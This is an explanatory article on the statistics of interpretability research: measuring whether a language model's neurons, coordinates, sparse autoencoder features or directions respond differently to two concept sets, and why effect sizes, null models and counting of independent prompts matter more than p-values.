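# When does a model component respond differently to two concepts? Null models, thresholds and effect sizes

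## What is compared when two concepts are said to activate a model differently?

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) from the previous layer's numbers. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record every activation exactly, but it is much harder to establish what the activations mean. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained neural networks, is largely an attempt to find out.

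One of the field's standard techniques is to record a model's activations on inputs about each of two concepts and look for where in the network they differ. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed such an experiment from neuroscience. They gave language models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, materials that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain, and looked for the numbers inside each model that were higher on the sentences. A model such as Llama-3-8B has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, which gives 131,072 numbers to compare. They called the highest-ranking ones, up to 1% of the total, the model's "language network".

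### What can serve as a component

Here, a component is any single number that a researcher can read from inside a model. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) represents this generally as a function $f(x)$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an activation value. It also treats a concept as a function, which returns the probability that the concept is present in $x$. In the simplest case, that probability is 1 for every input in one set and 0 for every input in the other. Four kinds of component appear in the literature.

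The most familiar component is the neuron. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes the tokens one position at a time. A neuron is one unit of that block. It takes the vector that arrives at one position, applies its weights and a nonlinear function, and outputs one number (Wilam, 2026, *Calibrated concept profiles*). OpenCoder-1.5B, the small code model that Wilam studied, has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons, or 147,456 in all.

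A component can also be a coordinate of a layer's output, which is one entry in the vector that the layer passes to the next layer for each token. The 131,072 "units" in Llama-3-8B are coordinates, not neurons. Papers use the word "unit" for both, so it is worth checking which one an author means. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) makes clear that it looks for grammar units among the MLP neurons, unlike earlier work, which looked at the outputs of whole layers.

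Sparse autoencoder features are units in a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. Researchers hope these features line up with concepts better than neurons do. To detect a concept, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the feature whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without the concept.

Finally, two concepts can be compared along a direction, which is a fixed set of weights over the coordinates of a layer. Projecting the layer's output onto the direction (multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding up the results) gives one number. Often the direction itself comes from a comparison. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, computed a direction for each of 240 character traits by subtracting the mean activation on responses that suppressed the trait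 from the mean on responses that expressed it. A direction built to separate two sets of inputs will separate those inputs, so a fair test of it needs new ones.

### From two sets of inputs to one number per component

Whatever the component, the procedure is roughly the same:

1. Collect two concept sets, A and B, with $n$ inputs in each.
2. Run the model on every input and record the activations.
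3. Reduce each input to one number per component, because a component has a separate activation at every token.
4. Average those numbers over set A, and separately over set B.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

If $a_{ij}$ is the number for component $j$ on input $i$, the result is the activation difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in B} a_{ij}$$

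The arithmetic is trivial. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the concept sets and into reducing many tokens to one number.

Concept sets vary widely in size and in how carefully they are constructed. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi et al., 2025) contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 stories about outdated photographs to look for components involved in reasoning about other minds. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 points of English grammar. Each pair contained a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one.

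Matching matters because subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. If the texts in A are also longer than those in B, the activation difference includes the component's response to length. In Wilam's treatment of the Python `for` loop, set A contains loops and set B contains the same word `for` inside strings, comments and names, so subtraction cancels the effect of the word and leaves the effect of its role as a loop. Wilam also tried to give both sets the same mix of surrounding code, but did not succeed for the eight kinds of statement where he could check. For these, the largest gap between A and B in the share of some neighbouring construct ranged from 0.19 to 0.68, against a planned maximum of 0.15, so part of the activation difference is attributable to the surrounding code.

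Reducing a component's activations to one number per input is called pooling. Suppose the activations over a five-token prompt are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.3 and 0.4. Last-token pooling gives 0.4, mean pooling gives 0.8, and max pooling gives 3.0. All three are in common use. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) sets out the argument for using the last token, which is that in a model that reads left to right, the final position often carries information about the whole sequence. With a chatbot, researchers must also choose whether to use tokens from the prompt or the response. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes one version averaged over the prompt, one averaged over the response and one from the last prompt token, and uses the response average in its experiments.

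The choice of pooling rule affects how well a classifier can detect a concept, and the size of the effect varies by concept. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. Each rule was scored by the probability that a simple classifier using it would rank a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764, but the gap widened to between 0.042 and 0.113 on moderately difficult concepts. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, found that on financial texts their best classifier for environmental content used the last token, while their best ones for social and governance content used the maximum. Both studies scored classifiers that draw on many components at once, so they don't measure how often changing the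 pooling rule would change the verdict on a single component. They do give reason to treat a difference found in one component as specific to the pooling rule used.

Smaller processing choices can also matter. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the absolute value of every activation before comparing them. A component whose activation was +3 on grammatical sentences and −3 on ungrammatical ones would then show no difference, even though its activations separate the two perfectly.

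### The standardised difference

A raw activation difference has no common scale. As Wilam points out, one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens, so that a difference of 0.5 is large for one and nothing for the other. The usual remedy is to divide by the component's own spread:

$$d_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{s_j}$$

The standardised difference, also known as Cohen's $d$, is the difference between a component's mean activations on the two concept sets, divided by $s_j$. Here $s_j$ is the component's standard deviation within a concept set, which measures how much its activation varies across inputs for the same concept. If the two sets are the same size but have different spreads, $s_j$ is conventionally the square root of the average of their variances. A raw difference of 0.5 gives $d = 2$ for a component with a spread of 0.25, and $d = 0.05$ for a component with a spread of 10.

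Wilam's unit is similar to $d$, but its denominator is the neuron's spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position in a prompt. Any such ratio can grow because its denominator shrinks, so both the raw and standardised responses are worth checking. As OpenCoder-1.5B trained, the neurons' spread on ordinary code shrank. The overall standardised response rose for 144 of 169 Python constructs, while the raw response fell for 148 of the 169.

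### Standard error, t and the p-value

The inputs in a concept set are a sample. Had the researcher written fifty other prompts about the same concept, the activation difference would have come out somewhat different. The true difference is the value one would get from an unlimited supply of inputs of the same kind, and the standard error is the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one. For two sets of $n$ independent inputs,

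$$\mathrm{SE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{s_{A}^2}{n} + \frac{s_{B}^2}{n}} = s_j\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the component's standard deviations in the two sets. More inputs mean a smaller standard error. The spread $s_j$ itself does not shrink as inputs accumulate, because it describes how the component varies from one input to another.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect under study is absent. The usual one is the point null, under which the true difference is exactly zero. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which describes a tool for matching neurons to concepts, instead uses the null that activations and concept labels are independent. This is a stronger assumption than equal means, because it also rules out a neuron having the same average on both sets but a wider spread on one.

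The test then expresses the observed difference in standard errors. The ratio is the t-statistic. Jamaa and colleagues, like most studies of this kind, use Welch's version, which allows the two sets to have different spreads and sizes. When the sets are of equal size, it reduces to something very simple:

$$t = \frac{\Delta_j}{s_j\sqrt{2/n}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

For a component with $d = 0.5$ and $n = 50$ inputs per concept, $t = 0.5 \times \sqrt{25} = 2.5$, so the observed difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

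The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. For $t = 2.5$ with 50 inputs in each set, it is about 0.014, counting differences in both directions, which is significant by the common threshold of 0.05. Because this calculation assumes that the component responds equally to the two concepts, 0.014 is not the probability that the assumption is true. Calculating that probability would also require knowing how plausible the assumption was before the test.

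Many studies compute $t$ but don't use it as a test. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Kryvosheieva and colleagues rank all components by $t$ and keep a fixed share from the top, 1% in their main analyses, and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* keeps the top 5%. Taking the top 1% of 131,072 components always selects 1,310, whether the contrast is between sentences and gibberish or between two random samples of the same text. A selected component has only ranked above others, which is a weaker result than passing a test.

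### Three claims behind "significantly different"

Suppose someone reports that a component responds significantly differently to prompts about cats and prompts about dogs. A reader could take this in any of three ways:

- The difference is not sampling luck. A new batch of cat and dog prompts would show it again.
- The difference is large. Activations on cat prompts stand well clear of activations on dog prompts.
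- The difference matters to what the model does. Its output on cats or dogs depends on this component.

The standardised difference $d$ measures how large a difference is, while the $t$-statistic and the p-value only help judge whether sampling luck could explain it. They cannot measure size because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of inputs as well as with $d$. A component with a tenth of the standardised difference reaches the same $t$ with a hundred times as many prompts. No statistic computed from recorded activations can show that the model relies on a component. That requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher removes the component's contribution and observes what changes.

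In published work, components that reliably respond differently to two concepts do not always have a large effect on the model's behavior. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split their sentence pairs in half and selected components on each half separately. The two selections shared 63% to 95% of their members, depending on the point of grammar, which is good evidence that the selections were not due to chance. But ablation did not reliably do the most damage on the points of grammar with the most repeatable components. Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the components with the highest $t$ hurt their models no more than removing control components did. Agarwal added directions to the activations during generation and found that those that detected a concept well often did little to bring it out in the model's text.

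*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, names two of the ways this goes wrong. Estimation error covers results that would change with another sample or random seed, as well as missing statistical corrections. A mismatch between estimand and claim arises when someone measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another, for instance by showing that a concept is readable from the activations and concluding that the network computes with it. Collecting more data helps with estimation error but not with the mismatch, and may even make the mismatch worse in practice, since a very small p-value can make an unsupported conclusion seem certain.

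The rest of the discussion depends on keeping the three claims separate. Sampling luck comes first because it is by far the easiest to rule out. It is easy to rule out because hardly any component in a trained network has a true difference of exactly zero, which is also a problem for the usual test.

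## Why does every component differ at least a little?

The difference in a component's activation between two concepts can take any value on a continuous scale, and zero is only one of those values. The difference can be nonzero for four separate reasons. Three come from the network and the concepts themselves, so they persist however many inputs a researcher collects. The fourth is chance variation in which inputs were sampled, and its effect shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

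### Two inputs rarely give the same value

A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, and almost every later step is a continuous function of those numbers. If a component's value varies with the input, two different inputs will give it exactly the same value only by coincidence.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this claim for the whole vector that a model computes at a prompt's last token. Their theorem is that different prompts almost surely give different vectors, where "almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting values of the model's parameters. The proof goes roughly as follows:

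1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on a page has no area.
3. One can construct a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere.
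4. Random initialisation therefore lands on a collision with probability zero, and a finite number of gradient descent steps does not move the parameters onto one.

They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

Two vectors count as different if they differ in just one coordinate, so the theorem does not by itself cover every component. But the same reasoning seems to apply to a single coordinate of a layer's output, because the difference in that coordinate is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, and it is easy to choose token vectors that make it nonzero.

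Activations in real models have finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes when it restates the theorem. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 distinct values from 1 up to 2, so two single prompts can tie on a coordinate through rounding alone. Two averages over 50 prompts each are much less likely to tie.

### Two populations rarely have the same mean

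Differences in the component's response to single inputs could still cancel on average. They would cancel exactly only if everything the component responds to balanced between the two concepts.

A component that responds only to prompt length can still have a true difference between dogs and cats. If its activation rises by 0.02 for each extra word, and prompts about dogs average 11.7 words while prompts about cats average 11.2, its mean activation differs by 0.01 between the two concepts. With a standard deviation of 0.2 within each concept, that gives $d = 0.05$. A new batch of prompts from the same two populations would have the same half-word gap on average.

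Careful matching can remove the gap in length but not every gap, because cats and dogs also differ in the verbs used with them, how often people write about them, and the kinds of text they appear in. Wilam's trouble with the code around his Python statements shows how hard it is to balance even one known property.

### A concept's direction touches almost every coordinate

The next reason applies when a model represents a concept as a direction, so that the presence of the concept shifts a layer's output along a fixed vector. Write the shift as $L v$, where $L$ is its length and $v$ is a vector of length 1 with $D$ coordinates. Coordinate $j$ then shifts by $L v_j$. The squares of the $v_j$ add up to 1, so the average square is $1/D$ and the typical size of an entry is

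$$|v_j| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}$$

For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, this is 1/64, or about 1.6% of the length of the shift.

Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of 1 within a concept, and the shift has length 3.2. Projecting the layer's output onto $v$ gives a component with $d = 3.2$. On that component, a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it about 99% of the time. This strong effect along $v$ is spread over thousands of coordinates, so a typical coordinate has $d = 3.2/64 = 0.05$, and the input with the concept scores higher on it only 51.4% of the time, where chance is 50%.

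How evenly the shift spreads depends on the direction. If $v$ points in a random direction, its entries follow a bell curve, and about 8% of the coordinates receive less than a tenth of the typical share. A coordinate receives exactly nothing only if the direction lies at a perfect right angle to it. The extreme case would be a network that stored the concept in a single coordinate and kept it out of the other 4,095. (Rotating the coordinates redistributes the shares, which matters for the choice between testing components one at a time and testing them together.)

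### Samples differ even when populations agree

Finally, suppose that two concepts really did have the same mean on every component. The observed differences would still not be zero, because each comes from a finite sample. If component $j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$ within each concept, its observed difference has variance $2\sigma_j^2/n$. Adding this up over all components gives the expected squared length of the vector of differences:

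$$E\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = \sum_j \frac{2\sigma_j^2}{n} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the components within a concept, and its trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances. Correlations between components do not change this expected value, but they affect how much the squared length varies between samples.

With 4,096 components of variance 1 and 50 inputs per concept, sampling noise alone gives the difference between the two mean vectors an expected squared length of $2 \times 4096 / 50 \approx 164$, or a length of about 12.8. Randomly splitting 100 prompts about cats into two groups of 50 and subtracting one group's mean from the other's could produce a vector of about this length.

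That is four times the length of the concept shift of 3.2 in the earlier example. With 50 inputs per concept, most of the difference vector would therefore be noise, even though the two concepts differ strongly along one direction. The expected squared length of the noise would equal that of the shift at 800 inputs per concept. At 20,000 inputs, the noise has a length of only 0.64, and nearly all of the difference vector reflects the true difference between the concepts.

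An ordinary significance test accounts only for this fourth reason. Because of the first three, a large enough sample will nearly always give a significant result.

### Where exact zeros do occur

Some components really do have differences of exactly zero, and in certain set-ups there are many of them.

A neuron can respond identically to different inputs if it uses a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a neuron outputs zero for every input that leaves it below its threshold. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many language models use. They list non-smooth functions and quantisation (rounding a model's numbers to a coarser scale) among the ways to deliberately cause a collision, where different inputs produce the same result.

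When a ReLU neuron's average activation is exactly equal for two concepts, it is usually because too few prompts were tested. Suppose a neuron is active on one prompt in 1,000. With 50 prompts per concept, it will be inactive on all 100 in about 90% of experiments, so the measured difference will be exactly zero. With 20,000 prompts per concept, it will almost certainly be active on some of them. The true difference is zero only if the neuron is never active on either concept, or if the two averages happen to coincide.

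Prompts that begin with the same tokens are a cleaner exception. Most language models are causal, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt in one set begins "Tell me about the cat" and every prompt in the other begins "Tell me about the dog", all components have the same values on the first four tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues use this causal structure to recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time. Given the tokens recovered so far, their algorithm tries candidates for the next one until the activations match.

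Any difference in the shared opening beyond rounding error is a bug in the code. The shared opening can also make an effect look small under mean pooling. Averaging over four shared tokens and a fifth that differs divides the difference by five.

Sparse autoencoder features are the largest group of exceptions, since their training forces most of them to be zero on any given token. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) measured how often features were zero in a small, fairly dense autoencoder attached to a one-layer language model. The autoencoder had 2,048 features and kept the 256 strongest on each token, so if it had used them all equally, each would have been active on 12.5% of tokens.

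Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the features in the standard, non-variational baseline were active at least once, but 75.4% were active on fewer than 1.25% of tokens, a tenth of the uniform rate. Even a feature active on 1.25% of tokens has a 28% chance of being inactive on all of 100 independently chosen tokens, and rarer features have a higher chance.

Larger and sparser autoencoders would produce many more zeros. With 65,536 features and 64 active per token, a feature would be active on one token in 1,024 if all features were used equally often. In an experiment that recorded one token from each of 100 prompts, such a feature would be inactive on every token about nine times in ten, giving a difference of exactly zero. That zero is weak evidence that the feature responds equally to the two concepts. Baker and Li did not compare concepts, so we can't tell from their figures how many features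 have a true difference of zero. But their figures do make it unlikely that a feature inactive throughout a small sample would stay inactive throughout a much larger one.

### The p-value grows more extreme with every input

Because $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, the verdict on a component with a small but nonzero true difference depends on how many inputs the researcher collected. For a component with $d = 0.05$,

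$$n = 200: \quad t = 0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$$

$$n = 20{,}000: \quad t = 0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$$

The first result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.62 and the second to about 0.0000006. The component and the overlap between its activations on the two concepts are the same in both cases, and only the number of prompts differs. For a true difference of this size, the p-value depends mostly on the sample size.

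The same thing happens across a whole layer. If the concept shift across the 4,096 coordinates from the earlier example has length 3.2 and a random direction, the true values of $d$ form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives the share of coordinates that an ordinary test would flag at $p < 0.05$, assuming independent inputs.

| Inputs per concept | Expected $t$ when $d = 0.05$ | p-value at that $t$ | Share of coordinates flagged |
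|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 29% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.0000006 | 70% |
| 200,000 | 15.8 | below $10^{-55}$ | 90% |

If there were no true differences, the test would flag about 5% of coordinates in every row. With 50 inputs per concept, a strong effect along one direction barely raises the number of significant coordinates above that level. With 200,000, nearly the whole layer is significant. Looking at the same network, a researcher could conclude from the first result that it handles the concept in a few specialised places, and from the last that it handles the concept everywhere.

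Correcting for the number of tests raises the value of $t$ that a component must reach, but with a large enough sample, even a tiny difference can reach any fixed value of $t$. A minimum-effect test instead checks whether $d$ exceeds a stated size.

### Brain imaging got there first

Neuroscientists have already run this experiment on people using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In a typical study, volunteers alternate between a task and rest, and researchers map the voxels whose signal follows the timing of the task. The map usually shows a few active patches and is blank elsewhere.

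Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how much of the blank area in brain activation maps was due to noise. They scanned three people 100 times each over ten visits, during a simple visual task that also required attention. This gave about nine hours of data per person. Task-related signal changes appeared in over 95% of the brain.

The conference abstract *What is the ultimate sensitivity of fMRI* shows that the share of significant voxels depended on the analysis. With five scans, about as much data as a regular study would collect, and a statistical model that tested only for a sustained response during the task, 16% of voxels were significant. With all 100 scans and a model that allowed a response of any shape, 95% were. Both the amount of data and the flexibility of the model changed, so the rise is not purely a sample-size effect.

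They interpreted the extra activations as real responses to the task and worried about false negatives, where a normal study misses such responses. They argued that the usual sparse maps result from high noise and overly strict response models, and do not show that brain function is localised. As evidence, they grouped voxels by the shape of their response and found that the groups were symmetrical across the two hemispheres, made anatomical sense and recurred in all three people, which would not happen if the responses were random noise.

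The signals could still be real but not come from neurons doing the task. A commentary in Discover reported the suggestion that the weak signals were artefacts of heart rate, head movement or blinking, and called the question open. A later study, *Task Dependence, Tissue Specificity, and Spatial Distribution of Widespread Activations* (Gonzalez-Castillo, Hoy and colleagues, 2014), used a stronger scanner and gave three people tasks of different difficulty. About 86% of the grey matter was active in the most complex task. The active area grew with the demands of the task and largely followed the outline of the grey matter. That fits a neural origin better than it fits head movement, although a harder task might also raise a person's heart rate.

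Schilling, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, got a similar result by averaging over people and regions, with 12 scans for each task. The tasks were as simple as tapping the fingers or watching a flashing checkerboard. They built their null model from scans of people at rest and corrected for the number of regions tested. Nearly every region still changed significantly with the task, including regions with no expected role in it. But the strongest responses were in the expected regions, such as the visual areas at the back of the brain for the checkerboard, so the sizes of the responses still showed the localisation that the map of significant regions did not.

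The same outcome is much easier to reach with a neural network. Blood flow and head movement don't affect its activations, so only the variation between prompts has to be averaged out. Running another 20,000 prompts takes computing time rather than more visits to a scanner. Bodily artefacts can't explain a small, repeatable difference in a network, but the difference could still come from either the concept or something else that differs between the sets, as it did for the component that responded only to length.

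### The crud factor

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about differences that are real but small and uninformative. Paul Meehl set out the problem in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), using the average IQs of boys and girls as an example. Two large populations hardly ever match exactly on anything, so a psychologist with enough data can expect to reject the point null, the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero.

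Meehl's main point was that more precise measurement makes it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics, but often makes it easier in psychology. A physicist's theory typically predicts a specific value, while a psychologist's theory often predicts only that some difference exists. Predicting which group will score higher makes the test a little harder, but a worthless theory would still get the direction right about half the time. The same is true of a claim that some component responds more to cats than to dogs. With enough prompts, about half of all such guesses would come out significant in the predicted direction.

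In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl called the null hypothesis "quasi-always false" and argued that readers learn little from tables of significant differences. His *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) lists the problem among ten factors that obscure the results of research and calls it the "crud factor", meaning that in psychology everything correlates with everything else to some degree. Unlike sampling error, these correlations exist in the population and would appear again in a new sample, but they are not evidence for the particular theory being tested.

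*Sixteen is not magic*, Tal Yarkoni's comment on a 2012 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, summarises a more recent version of the argument. If no effect is ever exactly zero, and some effects are too small to care about, then researchers with very large samples will report many trivial effects as significant. Keeping samples small so that only large effects reach significance does not solve this problem well. With 50 inputs per concept, a component needs an observed $d$ of about 0.4 to reach $p < 0.05$. A component with a true $d$ of 0.05 will occasionally reach that by chance, and the researcher will then report an effect about eight times too large. More data gives a better estimate of $d$, so it is a mistake to use it only to decide whether $d$ is zero.

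*Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), a review of how psychologists have used Meehl's idea of crud, objects that researchers often invoke it to dismiss small effects without having a clear definition of it, which makes it easy to discard unwelcome results. The objection seems right, and it applies to neural networks too. Someone who dismisses a component with $d = 0.05$ as crud is making a claim about how large the differences between unrelated concepts usually are in that model, and anyone with access to the model can check the claim by measuring those differences.

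## What counts as one independent observation?

Every calculation so far has depended on $n$, the number of independent inputs per concept. One objection is that $n$ is unnecessary because there is nothing to test. A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, so running the same prompt twice gives the same activations. If a component averages 1.31 over fifty prompts about cats and 1.28 over fifty about dogs, the difference on those prompts is exactly 0.03, with no measurement noise.

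The objection holds for those hundred prompts, but hardly anyone is interested in only those. "This component responds more to cats than to dogs" is also a claim about prompts that nobody has tried. The randomness comes from which inputs the researcher happened to choose.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this argument for the benchmark questions that researchers use to score language models. He treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinitely large population of questions, and splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

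$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's expected score on a question, which varies from question to question, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its score when it answers question $i$ repeatedly. Removing all randomness from the model's answers eliminates only the second part of the variance. In Miller's worked example, where answers are right or wrong and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so a third of the variance would remain. For activations recorded on fixed prompts, the second part is already zero, and all the variance comes from differences between prompts.

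(Determinism is also only approximate in practice. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one model with random sampling switched off produced 80 different completions. The cause was the way the server grouped requests. Such numerical differences should usually be tiny next to the differences between prompts.)

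### Tokens sit inside prompts, and prompts inside templates

If the randomness comes from choosing inputs, the number of observations should reflect how many separate choices the researcher made. Suppose she writes 10 templates, such as "Describe a day in the life of a ___", and fills each with 10 breeds of cat. The model writes one response to each of the 100 prompts, and she records a component's activation at 100 tokens of each response. She has 10,000 activations for cats, but they are nested, with tokens in responses, responses in prompts, prompts in templates, and templates in the concept.

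Values from the same group tend to resemble each other. For example, the tokens of one response share a subject, a style and much of the preceding text. To test how much this matters, the neuroscientist Paul Bogdan had R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer 50 multiple-choice exam questions. He recorded the layer-10 vector at every token, more than 10,000 in all, and trained a simple classifier to tell which response a vector came from. It was right over 90% of the time on vectors held out from training, compared with 2% for guessing.

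Bogdan found the figure so high that he suspected a mistake. A different kind of classifier reached 65%, which is still more than thirty times chance. Both classifiers could combine all the layer's coordinates, so their accuracy does not measure the correlation between tokens for any single component, which could be much weaker.

### How counting tokens shrinks the p-value

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this. It comes from Leslie Kish, and Didenko and colleagues apply it to language models. If values come in groups of $m$, and two values from the same group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent values by a factor called the design effect:

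$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 100 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7$. The 10,000 tokens carry as much information about the mean as $10{,}000/30.7 \approx 326$ independent ones.

A test that treats all 10,000 tokens as independent makes the standard error too small, and $t$ too large, by a factor of $\sqrt{30.7} \approx 5.5$. For a component whose mean activation differs between the two concepts by 0.05 standard deviations across tokens, the naive test gives $t = 0.05 \times \sqrt{5{,}000} = 3.5$ and a p-value of about 0.0004. After the correction, $t$ is 0.64 and the p-value is about 0.52.

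The error is just as bad for components with no true difference. The table shows how often the naive test would flag such a component at $p < 0.05$, again assuming a correlation of 0.3.

| Prompts per concept | Tokens per prompt | Tokens counted | Effective number | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 31% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 | 72% |
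| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 333 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 3,257 | 72% |

With 100 prompts, the effective number of observations cannot exceed $100/0.3 \approx 333$, however long the responses are. Longer responses add almost no information but greatly shrink the naive test's standard error. This problem differs from the growth of $t$ with sample size described earlier, where the small differences were real.

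The correlation also varies by component. It might be near zero for a component that responds to commas and near 1 for one that responds to the subject of a text. The naive test inflates $t$ most for the second kind, so ranking components by $t$ instead of using p-values would not avoid the problem.

Miller's benchmark data give a rough idea of how realistic 0.3 is, although they concern scores and not activations. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the grouping by passage made the standard error 3.05 times larger. By Kish's formula, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between questions about the same passage. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between versions of the same problem.

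### Averaging to one value per prompt

The simplest remedy is to average each prompt's tokens and run the test on the averages. In the example, 10,000 tokens become 100 numbers, and the ordinary formula applies with $n = 100$. The standard error is the same as the one from the design effect, because each average has 0.307 times the variance of a single token, and $0.307/100 \approx 1/326$.

The standardised difference does change when the unit of observation is a prompt instead of a token, because prompt averages vary less than single tokens. The component with $d = 0.05$ across tokens has $d = 0.09$ across prompts. A reported $d$ therefore needs its unit of observation stated.

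Biologists have tested this remedy extensively because single-cell genomics data have the same structure. Researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells, but the cells come from a handful of animals or patients. Cells correspond to tokens, animals or patients to prompts, and genes to components. Treating the cells as independent is an example of what ecologists call pseudoreplication.

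*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets. For each dataset, a conventional measurement on purified cells of the same type served as the ground truth. The six best methods all combined the cells of each animal or patient before testing. The same six methods lost their advantage when applied to individual cells, or to groups of cells formed at random regardless of which animal each cell came from.

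They then tested simulated data with no difference between the groups, and methods that compared individual cells still reported hundreds of genes as different. The number of false positives rose with more cells and fell with more animals, as the design effect predicts. These methods also found false differences when real, untreated samples were split at random into two groups. The falsely flagged genes were the ones that varied most between samples.

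They also checked some disputed findings in mice with spinal cord injuries. A separate laboratory measurement confirmed 3 of the 13 genes that only the most popular cell-by-cell test had flagged, and 5 of the 6 that only an averaging method had flagged.

*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* objects that the ground truth in the comparison on 18 datasets was itself a measurement averaged over many cells, so it favours methods that look only for differences in averages. A gene could be active at a very high level in a few cells in one condition and at a low level in many cells in the other, and averaging would miss the difference. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the experiments with no true difference, where every flagged gene was an error.

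Mean pooling has the same limitation. If that matters, max pooling or the share of tokens above a threshold still gives one value per prompt.

### Clustered standard errors and grouped cross-validation

Sometimes a researcher wants to keep the individual tokens, for instance because prompts differ greatly in length. A clustered standard error allows this. For the mean $\bar{a}$ of $N$ token activations $a_i$, grouped into prompts $c$, it is

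$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (a_i - \bar{a})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up how far each token in a prompt lies from the overall mean. These deviations largely cancel if the tokens are independent, but if they all lie on the same side of the mean, they add up, and squaring their sum makes the standard error large. The researcher does not need to estimate $\rho$ separately, and software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing model evaluations, does the calculation.

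The method needs many groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50, and say that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that clustered intervals also fail in simulations of small benchmarks, and recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups explicitly.

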